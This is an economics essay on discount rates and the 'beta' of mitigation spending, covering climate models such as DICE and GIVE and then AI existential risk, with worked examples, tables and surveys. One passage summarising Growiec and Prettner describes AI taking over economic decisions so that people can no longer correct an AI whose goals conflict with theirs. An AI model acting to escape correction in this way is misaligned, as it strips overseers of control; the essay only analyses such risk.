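Dietz and colleagues quantified the two effects using DICE, the best known of Nordhaus's models, which joins a standard model of economic growth to a simple climate model. Production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. Damage also reduces investment, so the economy is smaller in later years and emits less. This feedback, which the small model leaves out, partly offsets the negative effect of harm on beta.

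They modified the 2013 version of DICE and varied ten quantities, including productivity growth, population, the cost of clean energy and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air). They gave climate sensitivity an average of 2.9°C and a distribution with a fat upper tail, so that extreme warming was unlikely but possible. Their assumptions about damage at high temperatures ranged from Nordhaus's mild curve to a much steeper one proposed by Weitzman. They also varied how damage responds to income, using a distribution centred on damage proportional to income.

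For productivity, they used US and British records from 1820 to 2010. They let growth in each five-year period depart from its trend by a random shock with a standard deviation of 6 percent. About 42 percent of each shock carried over into the next period. Growth eventually returned to its trend, but each shock left the economy permanently larger or smaller.

They then drew 50,000 combinations of the ten quantities. In each one, they removed a billion tons of carbon dioxide from emissions in 2015 and recorded how much this raised consumption per person in later years. The beta for each year was the slope of log benefits against log consumption. The table shows the results for emissions close to business as usual.

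| Quantities allowed to vary | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2165 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Shocks, climate sensitivity and all damage parameters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

For the first fifty years, mitigation is almost as exposed to economic growth as stocks are. Its beta falls later because warming accumulates, so uncertainty about the climate affects consumption more. If the world cuts emissions enough to aim for a 2°C limit, less carbon dioxide accumulates and beta stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout. Cutting one more ton therefore acts more like insurance when the world has done little to cut emissions, though even then beta remains positive for two centuries.

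Under the small model, productivity shocks alone should produce a beta near 2, because damage in DICE rises at least with the square of temperature. The simulated beta is about 1. One likely reason is that in DICE each additional ton warms the planet slightly less than the one before, which offsets much of the increasing harm from each additional degree. The remaining beta comes mostly from damage being proportional to income, which Dietz and colleagues describe as a built-in mechanism towards a positive beta. The result therefore depends heavily on their average assumption about how damage varies with income.

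They conclude that the result comes from transitory productivity shocks rather than uncertainty about the long-run trend in growth. The runs show that shocks are sufficient for a beta near 1, but not that the trend is unimportant, because every run that varied the trend also included the shocks. Adding uncertainty about the trend left the figures unchanged, which is also what would happen if that uncertainty itself gave a beta of about 1.05. It would be safer to attribute the result to productivity growth in general.

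### Estimates since 2018

Later work also gives positive betas, though not always for the same reason. *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta* (Prest 2023) reports an average beta of 0.87 over the years to 2300. It uses GIVE, a newer model that includes uncertainty about growth, climate and damage together. Prest, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, puts the usual range at 0.5 to 1, with −1 as an extreme value. He also names economists who have argued for a negative beta, including Derek Lemoine, Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz.

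The 2023 version of DICE uses a beta of 0.5, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) chose in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* after reviewing the literature. They add half of a 5-point risk premium to a risk-free rate of 2 percent, which gives a near-term discount rate of 4.5 percent that declines over time. Prest reports that an earlier version of the paper had a beta of 0.6 and a market premium of 6 points, so the premium on climate investments fell from 3.6 points to 2.5 before publication. Lowering the discount rate by 1.1 points makes a benefit a hundred years away worth three times as much.

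Barrage and Nordhaus assume the beta of 0.5 in DICE, and it fits awkwardly with other parts of the model. They make damage proportional to output, at 3.1 percent for 3°C of warming and 7.0 percent for 4.5°C. With uncertain growth, proportional damage would push beta towards 1, as it did in the simulation by Dietz and colleagues, and a beta of 1 would raise the near-term rate in DICE to 7 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus also describe the climate beta as measuring the risk of climate investments "such as renewable power". But a wind farm's profits depend on electricity prices and demand, and may have a quite different beta from the harm that its clean electricity prevents.

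This table applies the rule r = rf + βπ to the main estimates, using the historical returns of 1 and 7 percent and the current returns of about 3 and 4.6 percent.

| Source of the estimate | Beta | Rate at historical returns | Rate at current returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues, benefits in 2065 | 0.97 | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Prest, average from GIVE | 0.87 | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 0.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% |
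| Dietz and colleagues, benefits in 2215 | 0.49 | 3.9% | 3.8% |

Moving from the lowest estimate of beta to the highest changes the discount rate by less than 1 percentage point at current returns, but by almost 3 at historical returns. The larger change makes a benefit a century away worth about 18 times as much with the lowest beta as with the highest.

Like Dietz and colleagues, Prest warns against adjusting the discount rate alone, and criticises DICE because its beta changes the rate but not the expected damage. The size of the missing correction to expected damage depends on how persistent growth uncertainty is. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1 percent and each year is independent, good and bad years mostly cancel, and average growth over a century has a standard deviation of only 0.1 percent. Prest finds this implausible. In GIVE, the standard deviation of average growth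 to 2100 is about 1 percent.

Persistent uncertainty of this kind raises the expected harm by a factor of e^(0.5β²σ²t²), where σ is now the standard deviation of average growth over t years. With a σ of 1 percent, the expected harm a century away rises by about 13 percent if beta is 0.5 and about 65 percent if beta is 1. These corrections are worth making, but the 2.5-point premium in DICE cuts the present value of the same harm to about a twelfth, and they would offset only a small part of that reduction. Prest finds that growth uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon (the present value of the harm done by one extra ton) because his model produces a fairly small risk premium. The premium averages about 1.3 points in GIVE and reaches 2.7 by 2300.

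His further claim that a higher beta almost always raises the social cost of carbon is weaker. He calculates that this holds whenever beta is above −1.27, even for harm 280 years away. But his threshold includes the logarithm of today's consumption, which he puts at $18,000 per person, so the threshold would change if consumption were measured in euros or in thousands of dollars. The logarithm appears because his comparison lets today's harm change along with beta. Holding today's harm fixed removes the logarithm and raises the threshold for harm 280 years away to 0.68. GIVE's average beta of 0.87 is still above that, so a slightly higher beta would raise the value of such distant benefits. With the same numbers, however, those benefits would be worth almost three times as much at a beta of 0 as at a beta of 0.87.

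### The case for insurance

Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner have made perhaps the best-known argument that mitigation is insurance. In the usual models, γ measures both people's dislike of risk and their reluctance to give up consumption now for a richer future. Raising γ therefore makes insurance more attractive but also increases the discount on benefits to richer descendants. Daniel and his co-authors used Epstein-Zin preferences, which give each attitude its own parameter. When they increased only the dislike of risk, the social cost of carbon rose. Dietz and colleagues take this as a sign of a negative beta, because people who dislike risk more will pay more only for something that reduces it.

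*Declining CO2 price paths* (2019), a later version of this work, finds that the best carbon price starts high and falls over time, partly because mitigation's insurance value shrinks. However, Dietz and colleagues point out that the earlier version assumed a fixed growth rate before accounting for climate damage. The richest futures were therefore the ones where warming did the least harm, so mitigation could only have been insurance. The earlier result shows what follows if climate damage is the main uncertainty about future consumption, but it isn't evidence for that assumption.

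A weakness of the DICE simulation is that a slope fitted through 50,000 futures mainly describes the ordinary ones, while the value of insurance can depend on a few terrible ones. Suppose consumption will be 2 or 4, each with a probability of 49.5 percent, and mitigation's benefit equals consumption in both cases. In the remaining 1 percent of futures, a disaster reduces consumption to 0.2, and the benefit is 4. The fitted beta is about 0.58, so the simple rule gives a discount rate above the risk-free rate. But with γ of 2, the benefit is worth as much as a guaranteed 3.4, although its average is 3.0, so the correct discount rate is below the risk-free rate.

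Dietz and colleagues included fat-tailed climate sensitivity and steep damage curves, and found that the relation between log benefits and log consumption in a given year was nearly linear. This makes a hidden reversal less likely for damage of the size that DICE can produce. They also accept that fat tails and deeper uncertainty may help explain why shares have earned so much more than their model predicts, and say that including these factors would require a new concept of beta. Their result is good evidence about moderate damage in an uncertain economy, but much weaker evidence about rare collapses.

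Property prices provide another kind of evidence. In Britain and Singapore, some homes are sold permanently and others on fixed-term leases, often of a century or more. The price difference between otherwise identical homes is what buyers pay today for the use of a home after the lease would have ended. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel, in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), found that hundred-year leases sold for at least 10 percent less than permanent ownership, which implied a discount rate below 2.6 percent for rents more than a century away.

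A discount rate of 2.6 percent is far below the historical return on shares. If rents grow by 0.5 percent a year after inflation, the rent due after the first hundred years accounts for about 12 percent of a home's value at that rate. At 7 percent it accounts for less than 0.2 percent, so buyers would pay almost the same for a hundred-year lease as for permanent ownership.

*Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* (2021), by the same economists and two others, applied this to climate policy. Housing is a risky asset that does badly in recessions and is exposed to climate damage. If mitigation is insurance against climate disasters, investors should accept a lower return on it than on housing, so 2.6 percent is an upper limit on the discount rate for its most distant benefits. This limit assumes that mitigation is safer than housing, so it cannot settle whether the climate beta is negative.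 Even if the beta is positive, the housing prices suggest that buyers discount risky benefits at a low rate when they are more than a century away. A climate beta near 1 would then reduce the value of distant benefits much less than a constant 7 percent rate suggests.

### Applying the method to other risks

The numbers for climate change depend on carbon intensity, the physics of warming and damage of a few percent of output, so they do not apply to other dangers. An analyst can still use the same method for another danger, but has to decide how growth affects that danger, how the loss depends on the size of the economy, and how much of the uncertainty about future consumption comes from the danger itself.

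A programme might make an asteroid impact slightly less destructive. Economic growth does not make an impact more likely, but a richer world has more to lose. Growth uncertainty alone therefore gives the programme a beta of about 1 if losses are proportional to output, and 0 if they are a fixed amount. The programme also helps only after an impact, when the survivors may have lost much of their consumption, which lowers beta. For a local impact, the effect of growth would outweigh this, as it does for moderate climate damage. If an impact ruined harvests across the world for years, the benefit would arrive when people were desperately poor, and the programme could be insurance despite the effect of growth.

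Varying only the size of the impact always produces a negative beta, while varying only growth, with proportional losses, always produces a positive one. An analyst therefore has to vary both to learn the sign from a model, and the ranges chosen for each will then largely determine the answer.

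## If AI risk is higher when growth is faster

AI might tie economic growth to danger more closely than carbon emissions do, since one technology could produce both. Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that rapid growth from AI is correlated with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous. If he is right, mitigation prevents the most disasters in futures where people would otherwise be richest. Its benefits would then have a positive beta and a discount rate above the risk-free rate.

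The argument assumes that one uncertain quantity, the capability of future AI systems, drives both economic growth and the risk of catastrophe. If capability stalls, the economy grows at about its usual pace and AI systems stay too weak to cause a catastrophe. If capability increases rapidly, growth and risk both rise.

Jones states this correlation without deriving it. In his first model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI, and each year adds a known amount of growth and a known chance of extinction. The model treats the AI's capability as certain, so there are no rich and poor futures across which to measure a beta. Jones uses it to work out how much risk would be worth accepting in return for growth.

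Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason to expect faster growth to go with higher AI risk. Once AI systems can do all economically valuable work, slow human decisions would hold back growth, and competition would push firms to hand those decisions to AI. Output could then grow at roughly the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Handing over those decisions would also leave people unable to correct an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs. Keeping people in charge would make the world safer but poorer, so on this account the correlation comes partly from choices about control and not only from AI capability.

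The financial half of the argument is older and comes from climate economics. Cochrane (2013), a finance economist, set it out in a blog post about a carbon tax, and readers have since applied the post to existential risk in general. He credits the idea to Robert Litterman, who wrote the Cato Institute article on climate risk as a hedge. Like Nordhaus two years earlier, Cochrane expected the carbon problem to be worst in the richest futures, so he concluded that climate investments need a discount rate like the return on shares.

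Cochrane allowed an exception, also from Litterman. Warming might release methane from frozen tundra and cause growth to collapse, and cutting emissions would, unusually, prevent that collapse. He thought the case for a high carbon tax then depended entirely on how likely the collapse was. He was also wary of insuring against every unlikely catastrophe, since paying heavily to prevent all of them would cost ten times GDP.

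Cochrane's argument applies only partly to AI. Successful AI research would probably raise growth, as the argument requires. But the catastrophe he treated as an exception is the main reason people worry about AI.

### A fast future and a slow one

A simple example shows how much the correlation could matter. Suppose consumption per person will grow at either 2 or 10 percent a year for the next ten years, with equal probability. Jones uses the same two rates, 2 percent for historical growth in the US and 10 percent for growth with extremely useful AI. Relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, and pure time preference, δ, is 1 percent. A mitigation project removes a small fixed share of the risk of a disaster ten years from now, and each disaster averted saves a fixed amount of consumption. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the disaster is too small to change average consumption noticeably.

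After ten years, consumption is e^0.2, or 1.22, times today's level in the slow future and e^1, or 2.72, times today's level in the fast one. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c² as much as it is today, and impatience reduces its value by a further factor of e^(−0.1). The stochastic discount factor is therefore

slow future: e^(−0.1) × e^(−0.4) = 0.607

fast future: e^(−0.1) × e^(−2) = 0.122

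Now suppose that the disaster is four times as likely in the fast future. Four out of every five disasters that the project averts would happen there, so one unit of expected benefit has a present value of

0.8 × 0.122 + 0.2 × 0.607 = 0.219

A discount rate of −ln(0.219)/10, or about 15 percent a year, gives this value over ten years. The table shows the same calculation for other patterns of risk. The last column is for disasters that each destroy a fixed share of the economy, so averting one saves 2.2 times as much in the fast future.

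| Risk of disaster | Present value of 1 unit, fixed loss | Rate, fixed loss | Rate, proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as high in the fast future | 0.22 | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| The same in both | 0.36 | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Four times as high in the slow future | 0.51 | 6.7% | 8.4% |

With a fixed loss, the project in the top row has a beta of about 1.7 (ln 4 / ln 2.2), because its expected benefit is 4 times as large when consumption is 2.2 times as large.

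The risk-free rate in this example is the 10.1 percent in the middle row, far above the 1 percent that safe assets have paid in the past. Growth averages 6 percent, so the Ramsey rule gives 1 + 2 × 6 = 13 percent, and the precautionary effect of uncertainty about growth lowers this by about 3 points. If growth were certain to be 2 percent, the same preferences would give 5 percent. The prospect of very fast growth therefore roughly doubles the risk-free rate, even before accounting for any correlation between growth and AI risk.

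Bond buyers evidently do not expect anything like this, since they accept a return of about 3 percent a year above inflation on ten-year bonds. Adding the 5-point gap between the top two rows to that 3 percent would combine two inconsistent views of the future.

The warning from Dietz and colleagues against changing the discount rate alone applies here too. Suppose an analyst believes the chance of disaster is 1 percent in both futures, then learns it is 4 percent in the fast one. The discount rate for a fixed loss rises from 10 to 15 percent, but the expected number of disasters rises 2.5-fold, so the present value of the project still rises by half. If the average risk stayed the same, moving from the bottom row to the top would cut the present value by 57 percent.

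The premium depends heavily on the assumption of 10 percent growth, which is extreme. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 14 percent probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5 percent overall.

Suppose consumption has a 14 percent chance of growing at 3.5 percent and otherwise grows at 2.3 percent. If the disaster is four times as likely in the faster-growth scenario, the discount rate is 6.5 percent and the risk-free rate is 5.9 percent. The correlation adds only about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5 in the first example, because an extra unit of consumption is worth nearly as much in one scenario as in the other. Beta is higher than in the first example, at almost 12, but as with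 the climate beta of −19, it has little effect on the discount rate because consumption hardly varies.

### Richer societies may buy more safety

Jones's correlation may also fail because rich societies can afford to be careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society whose technology, A, sets the most it can consume. It consumes a share x of this maximum and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky technologies. The hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, is

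hazard = m × A^a × x^b

Here m, a and b are positive constants. If society does nothing about safety, better technology increases the danger. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is greater than a, so a society that held its consumption constant and spent all its gains on safety would become safer over time.

They then work out the best policy, which is to spend nothing on safety while people are fairly poor, because extra consumption is worth a lot then and the future people might lose is worth less. During this period, the hazard rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent of growth. Eventually extra consumption matters so little that people start giving some of it up for safety, and if γ is greater than 1, the hazard falls fast enough to leave some chance that civilisation survives indefinitely. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar shape that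 economists have proposed for pollution.

The hazard falls on the far side of the hump because society balances two effects of consuming more. Consuming 1 percent more raises wellbeing by an amount proportional to c^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by b percent, which does harm proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. With γ above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard must fall in proportion to c^(1−γ) to keep the two effects equal. If γ is 2, a society that consumes twice as much eventually faces half the hazard.

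This fall depends on the catastrophe ending civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if a catastrophe only cut consumption by some percentage, people would not give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid it as they got richer. However, rules that a society adopted for fear of extinction might also make smaller AI disasters rarer. If they reduced both risks in the same proportion, a project that saved a fixed amount per smaller disaster would have a beta equal to a before the peak and −(γ − 1) well after it. With a = 1 and γ = 2, beta would go from 1 to −1. If losses grew with the economy, it would go from 2 to 0.

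The sign of beta therefore depends on where the world is on the hump. In their simulation, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and the peak is about 25 years away at 2 percent growth. After ten years of technological growth, the world would still be short of the peak at 2 percent but past it at 10 percent. If growth then returned to 2 percent, the hazard would be only about 1.2 times as high in the fast future as in the slow one, which implies a small positive beta. Several of these numbers are illustrative, so the calculation shows only that a hump can nearly erase the correlation within a decade.

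Danger might also come from developing new technologies rather than from living with them afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. In the simplest version, which Jones has also used, each 1 percent improvement in technology carries the same risk however quickly it happens. Ten years of growth at 10 percent involve about five times as many of these improvements as ten years at 2 percent, so the disaster is about five times as likely at that point if growth is fast. In the two-state example, this gives a discount rate of about 16 percent for a fixed loss.

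But the slow future only delays these steps. It reaches the same technology after fifty years instead of ten, and people are just as rich when it does. For a project that helps whenever the dangerous step comes, an extra unit of consumption at that point is worth the same in both futures, apart from pure time preference. A positive beta measured at a fixed date would then reflect the difference in timing more than a tendency for disasters to happen when people are rich.

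Whether faster growth raises AI risk depends largely on whether safeguards keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve over time at a rate that faster technology cannot increase. In that example, acceleration puts technology ahead of its safeguards and makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Some protections against AI are probably like this, because legislation and international agreements take years however capable AI is. Research on controlling AI may be different if AI systems do much of it, since faster growth would then bring better safety research as well as more dangerous systems. Today's safety research might also be less useful in that fast-growth future, which would further lower the beta of spending on it.

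Risk also needs good policy to fall after the peak. Even in a very rich world, competing countries or companies could neglect safety, because each would pay the full cost of its safety measures while everyone shared the benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. For the next decade or so, a positive correlation seems more likely than a negative one, because their simulation puts the world before the peak and AI could advance faster than governments respond. A positive correlation is harder to defend for benefits that arrive in fifty or a hundred years.

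### When danger and growth come apart

AI could also help someone start an epidemic long before it speeds up the economy. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

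That is a fivefold increase, slightly more than in the top row of the table, but it comes from a capability rather than growth. An AI could give expert advice on viruses without raising national income much within ten years. If such systems are equally likely in the slow and fast futures, misuse belongs in the middle row, and a project that prevents a fixed loss from misuse has a beta of 0. A war fought with AI weapons would not require fast growth either. If stagnation made war more likely, preventing war would have a negative beta.

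Experts also disagree about how much AI capability will raise growth. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes some who expect the automation of AI research to transform the economy and others who doubt it. It ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), partly to learn where they disagree most. Even if capability eventually raises growth, the danger could arrive first, while consumption is still close to its ordinary path.

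Fast growth also does not necessarily make most people richer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a sudden AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share going to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25 percent. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the public cannot buy. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the paper from his outline. He warns in the preface that one proposition, on whether households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the example does not depend on it.

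With such a split, the beta of mitigation depends on whose consumption one measures. In the two-state example, ordinary households would be worse off in the fast future than in the slow one if their share of consumption fell below 45 percent of its present level. If their share halved, they would be slightly better off in the fast future. If a disaster were also four times as likely in the fast future, the discount rate based on these households' consumption would be 6.7 percent, down from 15.2 percent, and the risk-free rate would be 6.0 percent. Total growth and danger would be as strongly correlated as before, but the correlation would barely affect the discount rate for a project that protects ordinary people.

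### Donors and AI shares

Donors who want to fund AI safety in later years have debated whether to hold shares in AI companies until then, and their debate provides some evidence on how financial returns move with AI progress. If AI progresses quickly, the shares should rise, and the donors would have more money when safety work was most urgent. This strategy, known as mission hedging, works only if money for safety does more good when AI progresses quickly, which is close to assuming that mitigation has a positive beta.

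Michael Dickens, in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, gives arguments for and against the view that safety money is worth more when AI progress is faster. He compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, any one of which might be the crucial one. An extra draw matters more if advanced AI is close, because if it is far off, someone else will probably draw the crucial idea in time. But if AI comes so soon that nobody could finish enough research, extra money achieves nothing. Dickens mostly assumed that the value of safety money rises in proportion to AI progress, and he admits that he had no strong justification for this.

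He then looked for a good hedge. Between 2008 and 2021, returns on an index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks. From 2012 to 2021, their correlation with growth in the size of AI models was 0.33 or 0.52, depending on how he measured size. The S&P 500's correlations with the same three measures were almost as high, at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50. He estimated the yearly volatility (standard deviation) of AI progress at between 4 and 20 percent.

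These figures give a rough estimate of beta if the benefit of mitigation rises in proportion to AI progress. Beta is then the correlation between AI progress and shares, multiplied by the volatility of AI progress and divided by that of shares. With a correlation of 0.2 and volatilities of 14 percent for AI progress and 16 percent for shares, beta is about 0.2. Dickens's lowest and highest figures give 0.04 and 0.6. A beta of 0.2 implies a discount rate of 2.2 percent at historical returns and 3.3 percent at current ones, both much closer to the return on bonds than to the return on shares.

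The estimate is probably too low for today. It relies on at most fourteen yearly observations from a time when, as Dickens noted, AI was not yet driving the share prices of the large companies that did most AI research. Chen shows that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has pulled further ahead of the broad market since 2023. The estimate also describes ordinary fluctuations in AI progress, whereas Jones's argument is about a leap in capability that has no precedent in the data.

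Dickens concluded that mission hedging is usually worse than a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. *When to diversify?* is somewhat more favourable to hedging. It treats the gain as an extra return, equal to the correlation between the investment's return and the good each donated dollar does, multiplied by the volatility of each. With Dickens's most optimistic correlation of 0.3, and volatilities of 25 percent for AI shares and 14 percent for the good done by each dollar given to AI safety, the gain is about 1 percentage point a year. *When to diversify?* suggests that a donor who cares only about AI risk might reasonably hold 20 percent of a portfolio in AI shares.

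That gain could disappear if other investors want the same protection. In Chen's model, households buy AI shares to insure themselves against losing their livelihoods to AI. If the breakthrough has a 1 percent chance each year, AI shares trade at about twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares, so donors who bought them would pay heavily for the hedge. The premium shrinks as the breakthrough becomes more likely to cause extinction, because extinction would make the shares worthless.

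No one appears to have published an estimate of a beta for AI catastrophe risk itself. An economist could construct one from forecasts of risk and growth under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* nearly supplies the risk forecasts. It asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and it asked many of its risk questions separately for different rates of AI progress.

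Beta is then the logarithm of the ratio of the risks divided by the logarithm of the ratio of consumption, as in the two-state example. The institute's survey of economists implies that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 after rapid AI progress than in the overall forecast. If consumption rose in proportion to the economy and each disaster cost a fixed amount, a 25 percent higher risk in the rapid scenario would give mitigation a beta of 1.

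## Catastrophes that leave survivors poorer

The calculations so far assumed a disaster too small to change people's wealth. But an AI disaster that crippled power grids or payment systems for years would leave survivors much poorer, and anything mitigation saved would reach them when they needed it most. Mitigation would then be insurance, with a negative beta and a discount rate below the risk-free rate.

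We can't use the simple rule r = rf + βπ to calculate how far below the safe rate the discount rate should be, but we can use the stochastic discount factor, because it depends only on how much people consume in each future.

### A 40 percent loss

Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year for ten years, and then an AI disaster cuts it by 40 percent. Let γ be 4 and δ be 1 percent. The loss makes an extra unit of consumption 1/0.6⁴, or 7.7, times as valuable as it would have been without the disaster.

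Now consider a project that pays only after the disaster, such as emergency food stores or manual backup controls for a power grid. For each unit of expected benefit, the present value is

e^(−0.1) × e^(−0.8) × 7.7 = 3.1

The first factor accounts for impatience and the second for ten years of growth. The discount rate is −ln(3.1)/10, or about −11 percent a year. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, a dollar spent on food stores is worthwhile if it provides at least $32 of benefit afterwards. At a discount rate of 7 percent, it would have to provide at least $201.

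With the same preferences and 1 percent chance, the risk-free rate is a little over 8 percent, so the insurance value lowers the discount rate by about 20 percentage points. Subtracting the same 20 points from today's risk-free bond rate of 3 percent would give about −17 percent.

For a disaster that destroys a share b of consumption after t years, the general formula is

r = δ + γg + γ ln(1 − b)/t

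The last term is negative and gets closer to zero as t grows. A 40 percent loss makes a unit of consumption 7.7 times as valuable whenever it happens, but the yearly rate spreads that factor over more years when the loss comes later. The rate is −11 percent for a disaster ten years away, −1 percent at twenty years and 2 percent at thirty. The factor of 7.7 is therefore a better guide to the insurance value than any single yearly rate.

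Past economic disasters give some idea of how large the losses might be. *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates* (Barro, 2013) uses a record of 185 disasters in 40 countries since 1870, each of which cut output per person by at least 10 percent. The average fall was 21 percent, and several countries lost 60 to 70 percent during the world wars. The table applies the formula to a benefit that arrives after a disaster ten years from now.

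| Loss of consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 21% | 0.6% | 0.3% | −0.4% |
| 40% | −2.1% | −5.2% | −11.4% |
| 70% | −9.0% | −19.1% | −39.2% |

A loss of 18 percent cancels ten years of growth and leaves survivors as rich as people are today. The discount rate is then 1 percent for every γ, because it reflects only impatience. The rate becomes negative when the loss exceeds about 26 percent if γ is 1, 22 percent if γ is 2, and 20 percent if γ is 4.

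For very large losses, the answer depends mostly on γ. After a 70 percent loss, a unit of consumption is 11 times as valuable as before if γ is 2, and more than 400 times as valuable if γ is 5. According to *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015), economists usually put γ in that range. Stern used a γ of 1, which Barro finds ironic because such a low value makes protection against disasters look much less worthwhile.

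The argument also requires the survivors to be poorer, which a deadly disaster does not guarantee. An engineered epidemic that killed a tenth of the population but left farms and factories intact might leave each survivor with slightly more to consume. Consumption per person would then not reflect most of the harm, and analysts would have to value saving lives separately.

### Preventing a disaster

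Food stores help people at their poorest. Much AI safety research has a different aim, which is to stop the disaster from happening, and that would save the whole 40 percent. The first units saved matter much more than the last, because people are less and less poor as their consumption is restored. On average, each unit saved is worth

[(1 − b)^(1−γ) − 1] / [(γ − 1)b] = 3.0

times as much as a unit in a world without the disaster, compared with 7.7 for the first one. The discount rate for prevention is therefore about −2 percent instead of −11 percent. With a γ of 2, it is close to zero.

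The discount rate for prevention is still far below the risk-free rate, so prevention is still insurance. But an analyst who applied −11 percent to everything an averted disaster would have destroyed would overvalue prevention by a factor of about two and a half. With a γ of 4 and a loss the size of Barro's historical average, the rate for prevention is about 4 percent. That is above today's safe yield but well below the 9 percent that the same preferences give when there is no disaster.

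### When a boom comes first

This is consistent with the earlier argument that AI risk may be higher when growth is faster. A disaster can make people poor even after a boom has made them rich, so the choice of discount rate depends on how much they consume after both.

In the fast future of the earlier example, ten years of 10 percent growth raise consumption to 2.7 times today's level. A 40 percent loss in that future, on the scale of a world war, would leave survivors with 1.6 times today's consumption, which is still more than people in the slow future have without any disaster. If γ is 2, the discount rate for a benefit paid after that loss is 10.8 percent, slightly above the risk-free rate of 10.1 percent, so mitigation would not act as insurance in this example.

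Whether the discount rate is positive or negative depends largely on how the survivors' consumption compares with today's. After this boom, a loss of 63 percent would return them to today's level. Whether mitigation counts as insurance depends instead on how the survivors compare with people in the other possible futures at the same date. The table gives the loss at which the discount rate falls to the risk-free rate. It assumes that disasters are too rare to affect the risk-free rate, that relief after a disaster provides a fixed amount, and that an averted disaster would have destroyed a fixed share of the economy.

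| When disasters happen | Relief, γ = 2 | Relief, γ = 4 | Prevention, γ = 2 | Prevention, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as likely in the fast future | 22% | 18% | 53% | 45% |
| Only in the fast future | 42% | 47% | 66% | 66% |

If disasters are four times as likely after fast growth, a project that provides relief is insurance when a disaster destroys more than about a fifth of consumption, while a project that prevents disasters is insurance only when they would destroy at least about half. The threshold is higher for prevention partly because the average unit of its benefits goes to people who are less poor, and partly because prevention saves more when the economy is larger.

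These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption of 10 percent growth. In the milder example based on the survey of economists, growth reaches only 3.5 percent a year in the faster scenario. If disasters are four times as likely in that scenario and γ is 2, relief is insurance for any loss above 3 percent, and prevention is insurance for any loss above 6 percent. Someone who expects AI to raise growth by only about a percentage point should therefore treat spending against nearly all serious AI disasters as insurance. The growth argument matters for large disasters only if AI might first make people several times richer.

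### What society would pay for the insurance

Barro calculated how much a society should spend to make disasters rarer. In his model, a disaster permanently reduces output. Spending a share of GDP each year lowers the probability of an environmental disaster, which he assumed would be 1 percent a year without any spending. He set risk aversion (γ) at 3.3 to match the returns on shares and safe debt.

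In this model, spending is worthwhile if the first 1 percent of GDP would cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by roughly 8 percent, from 1 percent to about 0.92 percent. If the same spending would cut it by about 18 percent, society should spend 4.2 percent of GDP a year. If the initial probability were half as large, spending would have to be twice as effective to be worthwhile.

In Barro's calculation, the cost is a fixed share of GDP every year. Because it rises and falls with the economy, he converts it to a present value using the equity return minus the growth rate, about 4.2 percent. He counts the insurance value as a benefit, through the high value of consumption after a disaster, so he does not also lower the discount rate.

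Barro also found that whether a lower market return justifies more spending on protection depends on why the return is lower. If people have become more patient, society should spend more. But returns can also fall because people mind risk less or expect smaller disasters. Both changes reduce the value of insurance by more than the lower return raises it, so society should spend less. Raising risk aversion (γ) from 3.3 to 5 increases the required return on shares, but it also raises the best level of spending from 4.2 to 7.2 percent of GDP if the spending is equally effective.

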